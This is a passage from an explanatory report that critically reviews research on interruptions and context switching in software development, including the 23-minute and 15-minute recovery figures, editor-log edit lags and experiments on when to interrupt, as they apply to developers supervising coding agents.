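In the same Gallup interview, Mark said that people resumed interrupted work after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. The 23-minute figure almost certainly comes from the observations in *Managing Currents of Work*, because other figures she gave (36 people, 12.2 working spheres a day and stretches of 10 minutes 29 seconds) match that paper.

The 23-minute average was measured, but it is the time until people returned to a task, and they spent most of that time on other work. In the earlier example of the billing bug, the developer turned to the agent at 10:01 and returned to the bug at 10:07, so an observer would have recorded a six-minute absence. Her three-minute resumption lag began only when she came back. An average absence of 23 minutes is therefore compatible with a resumption lag of ten seconds or ten minutes.

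The table supports this reading. The 24 people worked in an average of 2.26 other working spheres before they returned, and an average stretch lasted about 11 minutes. Multiplying the two gives about 25 minutes, almost exactly the measured absence. The calculation is rough, because the stretches in between may have been longer or shorter than average, but it suggests that little of the absence was recovery time.

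The 23-minute figure also can't be an average recovery time for every interruption. At that rate, recovering from 25 interruptions a day would take almost ten hours, but the 14 people who had that many were at work for 8 hours and 41 minutes, including lunch.

Most absences were probably shorter than the average, because a few very long ones must have pulled it up. For the 24 people, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average. People returned without a visible prompt in about 90 percent of cases, after 21 minutes on average. When a call or a colleague prompted them, the average was 62 minutes. The prompts probably didn't cause the longer delay, since colleagues are more likely to ask about work that someone has neglected for a while.

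The meaning of the figure changed as journalists repeated it. enrevanche's *Meet the Life Hackers* (2005) reproduces part of an October 2005 New York Times Magazine article about the observations. The article correctly reported that workers took 25 minutes "to return to that task". Poynter, a journalism institute, quoted the same passage. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which summarizes a Forbes article, instead gives 23 minutes as the time people need "to fully regain focus". Schelenz, writing for the University of California's newsroom, reports that recovering from an interruption can take almost half an hour. Mark explained the figure more carefully to Capuano, saying that people take about 25 and a half minutes to pick up the original project and that "there's a lot that happens in between".

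Some writers also name the wrong study. Stylist's *This is how many minutes it takes to recover from a distraction* credits the 23-minute figure to *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, the email experiment by Mark and colleagues. Participants spent only 20 to 23 minutes on each batch of emails, so that experiment could hardly have produced an average absence of 23 minutes. Wright On Communications' blog post *Taskus Interruptus* (2008) makes a smaller error when it says people cause most of their interruptions themselves, since the share in Mark's slides is 44 percent.

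In these observations, people who left a task usually worked on about two other things before they came back to it. If a developer stops halfway through reviewing one agent's change to answer another agent, she may take on a third task before she returns to the review. She would then have to recover from both the agent's question and the third task.

### Fifteen minutes to recover

The 15-minute figure has several origins. In the Game Developer article, Chris Parnin says it "gets tossed around" as the time programmers need to get back into the zone. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Abad, Noaeen and colleagues, 2018) cites Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, who wrote *Peopleware*, an influential book on managing programmers. DeMarco and Lister argue that after each switch developers need at least 15 minutes of concentration to return to flow, a state of deep absorption. The figure is a rule of thumb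 about flow, and developers can often do useful work before reaching it.

Van Solingen, Berghout and van Latum studied interruptions in software firms in *Interrupts: Just a Minute Never Is* (1998). Parnin and Rugaber report in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* that developers there spent an hour a day managing interruptions and typically needed 15 minutes to recover from one. Parnin and Rugaber write that van Solingen "observed" this, but the Game Developer article attributes the 15 minutes to interviews with programmers, so it is safer to treat that figure as the programmers' own estimate.

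The 15-minute estimate can't apply to every interruption an observer would count. At that length, 25 interruptions a day would take more than six hours, and an hour a day would cover only four. The developers in these firms may have had far fewer interruptions than the people González and Mark observed. They may also have been thinking of the memorable ones, so 15 minutes could be a fair estimate for a bad interruption but much too high for an average one.

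In a 2007 study by Microsoft and the University of Illinois, as described by the trade publication TMCnet, employees who responded to an email or instant message while doing serious work, such as writing code, took about 15 minutes to concentrate on that work again. Like the 23 minutes, this interval includes time spent on other things, in this case answering other messages and browsing the web.

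Parnin's own figure of 10 to 15 minutes is an edit lag, the wait before a first edit, taken from code editor records. It therefore includes any reading the programmer would have had to do anyway. Agreement among these numbers is weak evidence for a 15-minute recovery because they measure different things: the time to reach flow, a recovery time recalled from memory, an absence partly spent on messages, and an edit lag.

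### Twenty percent per project

Gerald Weinberg, a writer and consultant on software development, published the 20 percent figure in *Quality Software Management* (1992). In his table, a person with one project can spend all her working time on it. With two, she can spend 40 percent on each and loses the other 20 percent to switching. The loss rises to 40 percent with three projects, 60 percent with four and 75 percent with five.

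Weinberg offered these numbers as a rule of thumb, not as measurements. They imply that someone with four projects gets less than half as much done as someone with one. Of the developers whom Abad and colleagues surveyed, 13 percent contribute to four or more projects on an average day, but the survey did not test Weinberg's claim.

The rule fails for smaller units of work. The people González and Mark observed dealt with ten or more working spheres a day, and if each one after the first had taken a fifth of their time, they would have had none left after the sixth. A project also brings its own meetings, status reports and colleagues. This overhead may account for part of any time a person loses by joining another project, and she would have it even if she never switched in the middle of a task.

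The rule therefore doesn't show that a developer with five coding agents loses 75 percent of her time. The agents may be working on parts of one project, where she needs much of the same information for each, or on five unrelated projects. Replacing "project" with "agent" in the rule ignores this difference.

### Tasks that take twice as long

Another common claim, that interrupted tasks take twice as long, comes from *A Diary Study of Task Switching and Interruptions* (Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite, 2004), in which 11 people kept a diary for a week. Parnin and Rugaber summarize the study as showing that tasks resumed after an interruption were harder and took twice as long.

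A diary can't show that interruptions make resumed tasks longer and harder. Longer tasks leave more time for an interruption, and people are more likely to leave a difficult task and come back to it later, so resumed tasks would differ in this way even if interruptions had no effect.

The Game Developer article also cites the same diary study for an estimate that interrupted tasks contain twice as many errors. Parnin and Rugaber's summary does not mention errors, and a diary is a poor way to count them because people can only write down the errors they notice.

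A figure from an older study by O'Conaill and Frohlich has changed in a similar way. Mark and colleagues cite it as 41 percent of interrupted tasks not being resumed right away, while Parnin and Rugaber cite it as 40 percent not being resumed at all. The difference matters because people in Mark and colleagues' own observations resumed 77 percent of interrupted work by the end of the day, usually after doing something else first. Looking only at what people did immediately after an interruption would make much of that work appear abandoned.

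### What developers say

Abad and colleagues surveyed 141 professional developers in ten countries, who had almost 11 years of experience on average. When asked whether task switching is a type of interruption, 81 percent said yes. In explaining their answers, 59 percent of all respondents said that a switch adds to their mental load whether or not they planned it. Only 11 percent said that switching impairs their recall when it is unplanned and frequent.

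The researchers conclude that developers find planned switches and random interruptions similarly disruptive. The explanations partly support this, but the 81 percent figure does not, because the question was about what counts as an interruption. A developer may count both a planned switch and a production emergency as interruptions and still find the emergency much more disruptive.

The answers do suggest that even planned switches disrupt work. Most respondents said that daily meetings, which they know about in advance, take up more time than other interruptions and harm their performance. A supervisor who reviews agents' work at fixed times can finish a step of her own work first, but she still has to set that work aside and later remember where she was.

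Another question began with the words "A disruptive task interruption negatively impacts my performance" and asked respondents how. This wording assumes harm, so it is unsurprising that 97 percent agreed they need extra time to regain focus. The differences between the answers are more informative. While 95 percent agreed that they need extra time to complete the task, only 46 percent agreed that they make more errors, and 39 percent that the quality of their work suffers. Developers may lose more time than accuracy, but they also notice lost time more easily. A developer who repairs the wrong function after an interruption and finds out a week later may not connect the mistake to the interruption.

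Five percent of respondents said that it matters who starts the switch. One did not consider a switch an interruption if they had chosen to make it, although task records suggest that self-interruptions do more harm than developers believe.

In *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2014), Meyer, Fritz and colleagues surveyed 379 developers, observed another 11, and found a similar gap between opinion and behavior. Developers described a productive day as one when they complete many or big tasks without significant interruptions or context switches. Yet the observed developers switched often and still felt productive. Perhaps people judge a day mainly by what they finished, and remember the switches only when they finished little. If so, asking a supervisor at the end of the day whether her agents distracted her will partly measure how much work got done.

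### Interruptions that help

An interruption can take up one person's time but save another person much more. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 developers at Microsoft in 90-minute sessions. Parnin and Rugaber report that busy coworkers often unintentionally blocked these developers because they had information the developers needed to finish a task. Some of that information, such as why code was written a particular way, may exist only in a colleague's memory.

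The colleague may also benefit. One manager observed by Mark and colleagues called interruptions about his current work "interactions" and used "disruptions" only for those that made him change subject. The researchers counted only interruptions from outside the current working sphere, because these were more likely to do harm. The figure of 57 percent of stretches ending in an interruption therefore excludes the interruptions that people found most useful. The study reports people's opinions of these interruptions but does not estimate how much time they saved.

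González and Mark describe cases in which measuring time alone would be misleading. A developer with a report due the next morning overheard a colleague discussing software he supported. He stopped typing, walked over and told the colleague that the software needed a patch. He lost time on an urgent task but may have saved his colleague, and later himself, a longer search for the problem. Another developer thought an hour spent walking around and talking to other teams made him more productive because he could anticipate their changes.

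Mark also told Gallup about another of her studies, in which 17 NASA engineers cut the time they needed to design a spacecraft from six months to nine hours when they worked in the same room, partly because they caught mistakes immediately. But the engineers were all working on one design, so an interruption was likely to concern what the listener was already doing. Sharing a room also changed much more than how often they interrupted one another.

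None of these studies compares the time that interruptions save with the time they take up. A researcher would have to follow both the person asking and the person answering. If answering a question takes two minutes and recovering takes another five, the person answering loses seven minutes, but if the answer saves a colleague an hour, the team gains 53. An observer who watches only the person answering sees only the loss. Ko and colleagues observed developers who couldn't continue, but a count of blocked developers doesn't show how much time their colleagues would have lost by helping sooner.

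An agent that stops to ask a question resembles the blocked developer, and its supervisor resembles the busy colleague. If the agent can work on something else while it waits, a delay in her answer does little harm, but if it guesses and builds on a wrong assumption, she may have much more to review and undo later.

Colleagues who sit close together can limit the cost of interrupting each other. In Mark and colleagues' study, people with a teammate in the next cubicle were interrupted in 63 percent of their stretches of work, compared with 49 percent for those who sat apart, but their stretches lasted two minutes longer on average. Mark and colleagues think this is because neighbors could hear when someone was busy and waited until, for example, a telephone call had ended. Coding agents usually can't tell whether their supervisor is busy.

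## Records from code editors, issue trackers and repositories

Software can record a programmer's work for months. A code editor can log each command and change, an issue tracker stores which task each developer worked on and when, and a repository keeps every version of the code that someone submits. Researchers can cover far more work this way than by shadowing programmers, and they don't have to rely on diaries or memory. But none of these records marks context switches, so researchers have to infer them from pauses, task numbers or changes of window, and each method counts something different.

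### Dividing a log into sessions

An editor log is a list of events and their times. To find out when a programmer stopped and resumed work, a researcher chooses a minimum pause and counts a new session after every pause at least that long.

Suppose the developer with the billing bug opens a file at 9:00 and reads code until 9:08. An agent's question then takes her to another window, and she returns to the editor at 9:15. She reads for three more minutes, makes her first change at 9:18 and continues until 9:40. After a meeting, she opens the editor again at 10:00, makes a change at 10:04 and works until 10:30. If she never pauses for more than a minute or two otherwise, the same log gives three different results:

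| Minimum pause | Sessions | Edit lags | Average edit lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 3 and 4 min (one session has no edit) | 3.5 min |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 18 and 4 min | 11 min |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 18 min | 18 min |

If a break must last at least five minutes, the average excludes her first eight minutes of reading because that session contains no edit. Raising the minimum to 15 minutes means the agent's question no longer counts as a break, so the seven minutes she was away become part of an edit lag.

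In the best-known study of this kind, Parnin and Rugaber counted a new session after a pause of at least 15 minutes. They argue that the exact threshold matters little, because 98 percent of their 4.5 million events came less than a minute after the previous one, and they note that other researchers had used similar thresholds. But the remaining 2 percent amount to about 90,000 pauses of a minute or more, and fewer than 10,000 of those can have lasted 15 minutes, since the study found only 9,899 sessions. A one-minute threshold would therefore have produced about nine times as many sessions, and Parnin and Rugaber do not report how the edit lags would have changed.

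A 15-minute minimum also excludes most of the interruptions that an agent is likely to cause. In the ten-minute example at the start, the developer left her code at 10:01 and returned at 10:07, so the study would have counted the whole episode as uninterrupted programming. It would also have counted a new session when a programmer returned to the editor after spending 20 minutes looking for an example in her browser, although she never left the task. Parnin and Rugaber acknowledge that they had no record of what people did outside the editor.

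### Edit lag in ten thousand sessions

The code editors of 85 programmers recorded the sessions in 2005. Twelve of the programmers worked at one company and used Visual Studio, and the other 73 were volunteers who used Eclipse. Parnin and Rugaber proposed edit lag as a measure because they expected programmers to need minutes to recover, rather than the seconds typical of laboratory experiments.

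The researchers removed sessions shorter than a minute, which left 7,492, and 5,175 of these contained an edit. The edit lag was under a minute in 10 percent of the sessions with an edit and over 30 minutes in about 30 percent. The other 2,317 sessions had no edit, so no edit lag could be measured. Some were what the researchers call "dabbling sessions" early in the day, in which programmers looked around for a few minutes.

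Removing the shortest sessions probably made quick starts look rarer than they were. A programmer who opened the editor, corrected one line and left within a minute had an edit lag of under a minute, but the study excluded her session. If a quarter of the 2,407 excluded sessions contained an edit, the share of quick starts would rise from 10 to about 19 percent.

For the Visual Studio users, the log also recorded visits to methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, like the rounding function. In 209 of 1,213 sessions, or 17 percent, the programmer made her first change in the method she had edited last. She looked at other code first in 118 of these sessions, and visited no other method first in the remaining 91, or 7.5 percent of all sessions. Programmers typically visited several places before their first change, seven on average.

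Programmers who went straight back to the method they had last edited usually began editing again sooner than those who visited other code first. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| Edit lag | First change in the last edited method | After visiting other code |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |
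| Over 30 minutes | 8% | 19% |

An editor that reopened the last edited method would not necessarily halve the delay. Programmers chose where to resume, and those who went back to the same method may have had only a small, obvious change left to make. The groups also seem to overlap, because the 118 sessions in which programmers looked elsewhere and then came back fit both descriptions. The last edited method was the right place to start in only about one session in six. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that programmers may prefer to stop at a natural break in the work, so their next change belongs somewhere else.

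The two groups also differed greatly, which the combined figures don't show. If editing began within a minute in 16 percent of the Visual Studio sessions with visits to other code, then it did so in at least 15 percent of all Visual Studio sessions. The Eclipse users must then have started that quickly in fewer than 10 percent of their sessions for the combined share to be 10 percent. By the same reasoning, they took over 30 minutes in about a third of their sessions, while the Visual Studio users did so in fewer than a fifth. The groups may have done different work, and their editors recorded edits differently, one for each word typed in Eclipse and one for each line changed in Visual Studio. Whatever the reason, neither the 10 percent nor the 30 percent figure describes a typical programmer well.

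### Why edit lag is not the cost of an interruption

An edit lag of eight minutes overstates the recovery time if the programmer would have needed some of those minutes before the edit even without the break. Parnin and Rugaber had no comparison group to test this. They could have looked for one in the same logs by measuring how long programmers read between finishing one change and starting another without a break. If that usually takes six minutes, and the first edit of a session comes after eight, the break accounts for about two.

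Developers spend about 70 percent of their time understanding code, according to a study of editor logs by Minelli and others, cited in *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A developer who traces a rounding error through six files before changing one line has a long edit lag because the task was to find that line.

Parnin and Rugaber's results suggest that many long edit lags consist of such work. Programmers consulted a list of tasks or bugs in 9 percent of sessions, and the editor's list of errors and warnings in 9 percent. In three quarters of these sessions, the edit lag was over 30 minutes. The researchers think these programmers may have been planning or dealing with a difficult configuration problem. A long edit lag also leaves more time to open a list, so the association does not show that lists slow anyone down.

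The log also doesn't record why a session began. The programmer may have returned from a colleague's question, lunch or a night's sleep, and she may have started a new task instead of resuming the old one. Parnin and Rugaber therefore call their values an upper bound on the time spent resuming. That bound is reasonable for the delay between opening the editor and making the first edit, but not for the whole recovery, which may begin before she opens the editor and continue after that edit.

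The study measured the wait before an edit and did not identify which tasks had been interrupted. Other researchers have sometimes overlooked these limits. For example, Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues cite the study as showing that programmers often spend 15 to 30 minutes reconstructing their context before they resume interrupted tasks.

Edit lag is even less suitable for someone who supervises agents. She may spend a morning reading changes and answering questions without editing anything herself, and so have no edit lag. If the log also counts the agent's edits, the lag may be a few seconds because the agent was already editing when she started. Neither result would help estimate how long she took to understand the work.

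### Tasks that developers set aside themselves

An issue tracker can show which task a developer left and whether she returned to it. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues examined 4,910 tasks recorded by 17 professional developers at Arcurve, a software services company in Calgary. They selected 100 interruptions for each developer and classified them by eight characteristics, such as whether the developer changed projects and whether she started the switch herself. They also surveyed 132 developers from various companies.

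They called an interruption more disruptive if the task stayed suspended for longer or if the developer worked on more tasks in between. However, they also report that in their earlier studies, the length of an interruption had no significant effect on how long the interrupted task took. If long suspensions made recovery much harder, those tasks would probably have taken longer.

Self-interruptions were more disruptive than external interruptions by at least one of two measures for all five types of work studied: programming, testing, architecture, interface design and deployment. Eight of the ten comparisons were statistically significant. Yet 81 percent of the survey respondents considered external interruptions more disruptive, mostly because they are unexpected and outside the developer's control.

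This contrast may partly reflect why developers left their tasks, since some of their reasons would also have kept them away for longer. When asked why they interrupted themselves, 30 percent said they were blocked, for example by a technical problem, and another 16 percent said they needed more information. A developer who stops because a test server is down can't continue until someone repairs it. She may be away for two days and complete three other tasks, then need only ten seconds to remember where she was, but the definition used here would still count the interruption as very disruptive. If a colleague interrupts her with a question, she can return to her task as soon as she has answered.

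People who are free to decide may also leave the tasks that can best wait, and then hurry less to return to them. The study included a change in priority among its eight characteristics, but tasks with the same priority can still differ greatly in how long they can wait.

Some of the characteristics were also hard to separate. The researchers measured their association with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no characteristics are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. For interrupted programming tasks, the coefficient between self-interruption and a move to a different type of work was 0.82. Developers who chose to switch nearly always changed the type of work too, so it is difficult to tell which of the two kept them away for longer.

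The very small p-values, some below one in a hundred million, don't resolve this, because the test treats all 1,700 interruptions as independent when they came from just 17 people. If a few developers often interrupt themselves and also tend to leave tasks for days, they can produce a strong association that would not appear in another group of 17.

There is better evidence that self-interruptions are disruptive in themselves. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues cite experiments by Katidioti and others that directly compared self-interruptions with external ones and also found self-interruptions more disruptive. The suggested reason is that people who interrupt themselves must spend extra time deciding to switch. The developers at Arcurve may have spent this extra time too, but it was presumably only seconds and couldn't explain suspensions that differ by hours or days.

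The survey results and the task records also differed on architecture, the design of a system's overall structure. In the survey, 89 percent of respondents said that switching does moderate or high harm to architecture work, a larger share than for programming or testing. In the records, architecture tasks were less vulnerable than programming and testing tasks wherever the difference was significant. Both findings could be right, because the respondents may have been thinking of the effort of recovering a complicated design, which the length of a suspension does not measure.

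Trackers are more useful for finding abandoned work, which edit lag leaves out. In a preliminary analysis of 44,515 tasks by 23 developers at another company, SET GmbH, the developers switched away from 59 percent of their daily tasks and never resumed 29 percent of the tasks they left.

### Interruptions late in the day

*Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Ruhe and Bauer, 2017), an earlier study at Arcurve, compared how interruptions affect requirements engineering, the work of establishing what software has to do, and other development tasks. It examined 5,076 tasks recorded by 19 developers and surveyed 25 people at the company. Wherever the two kinds of task differed significantly, requirements tasks were more vulnerable to interruption. Requirements work depends heavily on communication, so a task may stay suspended because the developer is waiting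 for an answer rather than because she finds it hard to resume.

The study uses the term "resumption lag" for the number of days a developer was away from a task, not the time she needed to get back into it after returning.

Measuring in days affects one of the main findings. Developers returned the same day to 63 percent of the requirements tasks interrupted in the morning, but only 39 percent of those interrupted in the afternoon. The researchers conclude that afternoon interruptions are more disruptive and advise developers to avoid voluntary switches late in the day. But a developer interrupted in the afternoon has less of the working day left in which to return. If one developer left a task at 10 a.m. and another at 4 p.m., and each returned after three working hours, only the first would resume the same day. The same pattern would therefore appear even if the time of day made no difference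 to memory, though the advice may still be good because a half-finished thought is hard to remember overnight.

Only 9 percent of respondents in this study agreed that self-interruptions harm their productivity, compared with 89 percent for external interruptions, a wider gap than in the later survey. In the task records, self-interruptions again led to longer absences from the original task and more work on other tasks before returning to it. Both studies draw on the same tracker at the same company and use nearly the same definitions, so the second result adds little independent support to the first.

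### Several projects at once

Vasilescu and colleagues (2016) studied people who contribute to several projects on GitHub. They distinguished between the number of projects a developer works on and how often she switches between them. According to summaries in two papers by Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues, developers with several projects produced more than others, but those who switched frequently within a day were less productive.

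The two results are compatible because a developer can have many projects and still switch rarely. If she works on one project on Monday, another on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday, her breadth is three, but she never switches within a day. A colleague who alternates between two projects every hour has a smaller breadth but a much higher switching rate.

Some multitasking therefore went with higher output, but may not have caused it. Productive developers probably receive more invitations to join projects and have more time left for them. A second project could also help, because a developer who is waiting for someone on one project can continue on the other, and what she learns on one may be useful on both. In a survey by Vasilescu and colleagues, the reason developers most often gave for switching was dependencies between projects. Someone who fixes a library because her own program needs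 the fix keeps much of the same information in mind, so her switch is likely to be less disruptive than a move between unrelated projects.

Low output could cause daily switching as well as result from it. A developer who gets stuck on every project may move from one to the next and finish little. A repository also contains only the work that people submit, so if a developer spends three hours on a problem and submits nothing, neither the work nor the switch appears.

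Tregubov and colleagues (2017) used work logs in which developers recorded their own time. Developers who were involved in two or more projects on a typical day spent 17 percent of their effort on interruptions from other projects, or about 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. This is close to the 20 percent loss that Weinberg's rule assigns to the second project. However, the loss in Weinberg's rule rises steeply with each project, while the number of projects in the work logs was strongly correlated with the number of interruptions but only weakly with the effort spent on them. Developers with many projects may have had shorter interruptions, or they may have stopped recording the short ones accurately.

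The 17 percent also should not all count as waste, because a developer who leaves one project to repair a fault in another is doing necessary work. To find the time lost to switching, a researcher would have to separate handling time from orientation time and resumption lag.

Cruz and colleagues (2017) found in editor records that more fragmented work was associated with lower productivity over a whole session, especially when the suspensions were long. This fits the theory of fading goals better than the earlier finding that the length of an interruption made no significant difference to the task. Difficult work could also explain the result, since programmers may pause more often and edit more slowly when they don't know how to proceed.

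Meyer and colleagues (2017) monitored developers' computers and asked them how productive they felt. They found that perceived productivity was related to work habits, including the amount of user input, email and planned meetings. The result helps explain what makes a day feel productive, but how productive people feel may differ from how much they produce.

### Two years of returns to the editor

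Sergeyuk and colleagues studied anonymous logs from JetBrains code editors covering the two years from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They compared 400 devices on which someone used the JetBrains AI Assistant at least once a month from April to October 2024 with 400 on which nobody ever used it. The assistants of this period mostly completed code and answered questions in a chat, so the results predate the widespread use of agents that work alone for long stretches.

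This study counts a switch each time a developer returns to the editor's window from any other window. Looking up a function in a browser and coming back counts as one switch, even though the developer never left the task. Closing the billing code and opening the login code in the same editor doesn't count, and neither does asking an assistant inside the editor a question. The count therefore measures how often people use other programs, and only roughly indicates how often they switch context.

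Among AI users, the number of switches rose by about 6.4 a month, and among non-users it fell by about 7.6. These figures are slopes. The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's monthly counts, which in simplified form is

$$\text{switches in month } t = a + b\,t$$

where *a* is a starting level that can differ for each device and *b* is the average change from one month to the next. A slope of 6.4 means that the AI users' monthly total was higher by another 6.4 in each successive month. Over the 23 steps between the first month and the last, this adds up to about 147 more switches a month, or seven more per working day. For non-users, the total fell by about 175 a month, or eight per working day.

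The second slope is somewhat uncertain because the paper bases the decrease of 7.6 on a "negative interaction effect", which in this kind of model is normally the difference between the two groups' slopes. If 7.6 is that difference, the non-users' slope was 6.4 minus 7.6, a decrease of only about 1.2 switches a month. However, the paper's summary and chart caption both give 7.6 as the non-users' own decrease, so that is probably the intended meaning.

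Whether an increase of seven a day is large depends on how often people switched to begin with. The paper charts the monthly averages but gives no baseline number or percentage change in its text. An extra 147 returns to the editor a month would be a 15 percent increase for someone who started at 1,000 and a 5 percent increase for someone who started at 3,000. JetBrains Research's *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), the company's own account of the study, calls the increase slight. It also notes that the AI users' monthly average was higher overall, so part of the difference between the groups is separate from the trend.

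AI users may also have switched more because they did more in the editor. The number of characters they typed per month grew by 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users. If their typing grew proportionally faster than their switching, they were switching less often for a given amount of code. The number of switches per hour in the editor would better indicate whether their work had become more fragmented.

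The study also does not compare the same people before and after they adopted AI. The slope covers all 24 months, including those before a developer first tried the assistant, and the researchers did not align the records by each developer's start date. Developers chose whether to use the assistant, and Sergeyuk and colleagues warn that those who did may have differed in motivation, experience or type of work. Some developers classed as non-users may have used ChatGPT in a browser or another company's assistant, and their returns to the editor because of AI would then have been counted in the non-user group. The researchers therefore treat the difference as an association and do not claim that AI caused it.

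In the study's survey of 62 AI users, 53 percent said that AI tools had not changed how often they switch contexts. Another 26 percent reported an increase and 21 percent a decrease, a difference of three people. One respondent said he no longer had to switch to a search engine. Sergeyuk and colleagues see a gap between what developers do and what they notice. The evidence for this is fairly strong for editing, where half of the respondents saw no change although deletions in the logs rose steeply.

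The case is weaker for context switching. The survey respondents came from a separate panel, so nobody knows whether those who noticed no change were switching more. The survey question was also about switches "between different tasks or thought processes", while the logs recorded changes of window. A developer who now switches to her browser seven more times a day to check a chatbot's answers about the bug she is working on could truthfully report no change.

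## Choosing the moment to interrupt

Most of the figures so far are averages over interruptions at both good and bad moments. Suppose the agent's question had reached the developer with the billing bug at 10:04 instead of 10:00, just after she had confirmed that the rounding function runs twice and made a note of it. She would then have been at a breakpoint and should have had less to recover. Software that held the question for those four minutes could make it less disruptive, as long as the question can wait and the software can recognize a good moment.

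### Four ways to deliver an interruption

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes how an air traffic controller interrupted an airline crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist. The crew never resumed the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. The same interruption would probably have been harmless a few minutes earlier.

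McFarlane compared four ways to deliver an interruption in an experiment with 36 people, most of them engineering students. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. Each character had to bounce once at each of three places to survive. Small matching tasks kept interrupting the game, and players had to pick the shape that matched a sample by color or form.

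| Way | What decides the moment | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The arrival of the message | The matching task covers the game at once |
| Negotiated | The person, after a short notice | A flash of 0.15 seconds announces the task, and the player opens it when she likes |
| Mediated | A program that estimates how busy the person is | The program holds tasks while many characters are in the air |
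| Scheduled | A timetable | Waiting tasks appear together every 25 seconds |

Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 characters and 80 matching tasks. Everyone tried all four conditions in a counterbalanced order, after an hour of practice. The game continued behind the matching task, and players could return to it before finishing every waiting task only in the negotiated condition.

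Where two ways share a cell below, McFarlane recommends or warns against them equally.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Characters saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Matching tasks completed | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Delay until a matching task was done | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Number of wrong matches | All but immediate | Immediate |
| Time per matching task once on screen | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
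| Switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane prints one player's scores as an example. Out of 118 characters, this player saved 80 without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

No method of interrupting players was best on every measure, because players had to divide their time between the game and the matching tasks. Those who could postpone a matching task did so to protect their performance in the game, so they took longer to start the matching tasks and left more of them undone. McFarlane concludes that negotiation, which lets people postpone an interruption, is the best choice overall, except where small delays in handling the interruption are critical.

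The mediated condition is the closest to software that looks for a good moment to interrupt, and its results were mixed. Players made fewer wrong matches than in the immediate condition, but they did not save significantly more characters. The program estimated workload only by counting the characters on the screen, whereas a player could also see how close they were to the ground. Three characters high in the air could leave her more time than one about to hit the ground. A better estimate of her workload might have produced a better result.

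The poor result for scheduling depends partly on the timetable. About seven matching tasks accumulated in 25 seconds, and players had to clear them all while characters they couldn't see kept falling. The short trials may also have made scheduling seem to leave more tasks unfinished than it would over a working day. If the first batch came after 25 seconds, the last came 20 seconds before the end, and the five or six tasks that arrived after it never appeared. But batches had an advantage that would also exist in an office, because players switched less often and had to turn their attention from the game only for the first task in each batch. This may be why they were faster per task.

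Counts of wrong matches are also hard to compare across conditions, because players completed more matches in the immediate condition than in the negotiated or scheduled ones and so had more chances to make mistakes. When McFarlane compared errors as a share of the matches attempted, only the immediate and scheduled conditions differed significantly from each other.

Seventeen players liked negotiation best, seven mediation, six immediate delivery and five the schedule. On several measures, players tended to do best with the method they ranked first, but they ranked the methods afterward and may have preferred the one they noticed themselves doing well with. Players had also rated their own skill at handling interruptions before they started, and these ratings had no strong relation to their performance.

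McFarlane designed the experiment to resemble jobs such as air traffic control, where the work continues without the operator. In the game, things can fall to the ground while the player is away. A developer's code normally stays as she left it during an interruption of similar length, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much an absence harms her task.

### Interruptions between steps

In the mediated condition, the timing of interruptions depended on workload. Other researchers have based it on the structure of the task. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reason that finishing a task frees mental resources that the person has not yet committed to the next one, so an interruption between tasks should be less disruptive.

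In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey looked for such boundaries by showing 25 people screen recordings of three computer tasks. Viewers watched each recording twice, marking the large steps the first time and the small ones the second. Their agreement ranged from 60 to 80 percent. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would fall between small steps that many viewers had marked, and the worst in the middle of steps on which viewers disagreed.

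| Task | Predicted best moment | Predicted worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | Just after a correction | While typing or selecting a correction |
| Watch a news clip and summarize it | After writing the summary, before saving | While watching the clip |
| Find a professor's publication online | After copying the citation, before saving | While searching the list of publications |

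Another 16 people, all students, then did 12 of these tasks each. Each task was interrupted at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, a random moment, or not at all. The interruption was a news paragraph that filled the screen, and the student had to choose a headline for it. An experimenter watched the student's screen from another computer and manually sent the interruptions at the predicted best and worst moments.

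Students rated interruptions at the best moments 56 percent less annoying than those at the worst moments and 43 percent less annoying than those at random moments. The comparison with random moments is more useful, because software isn't normally designed to interrupt at the worst moment. Students also reported less frustration, time pressure and mental effort when interrupted at the best moments, and thought the application showed more respect for their task.

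Boundaries may not explain all of this advantage. In two of the three tasks, the predicted best moment came when students only had to save the file, so they had almost nothing to resume. At the worst moment in the video task, the interruption covered a clip that students had to summarize, and missing part of it may have annoyed them. Only the correction task compares two moments that are otherwise similar, because a student who had just corrected one word still had others to correct.

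How far a person has progressed through a task can matter in itself. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that instant messages early in a search task were more likely to make people forget the goal of the search than later messages. To separate the effect of progress from the effect of being at a boundary, an experiment would have to compare boundaries with other moments at the same distance from the end of a task.

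The ratings also covered each task as a whole, including the interruption, so they don't isolate the return to the task. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) cites earlier research in which waiting for a better moment to interrupt reduced the harm to completion time and error rates, as well as to mood.

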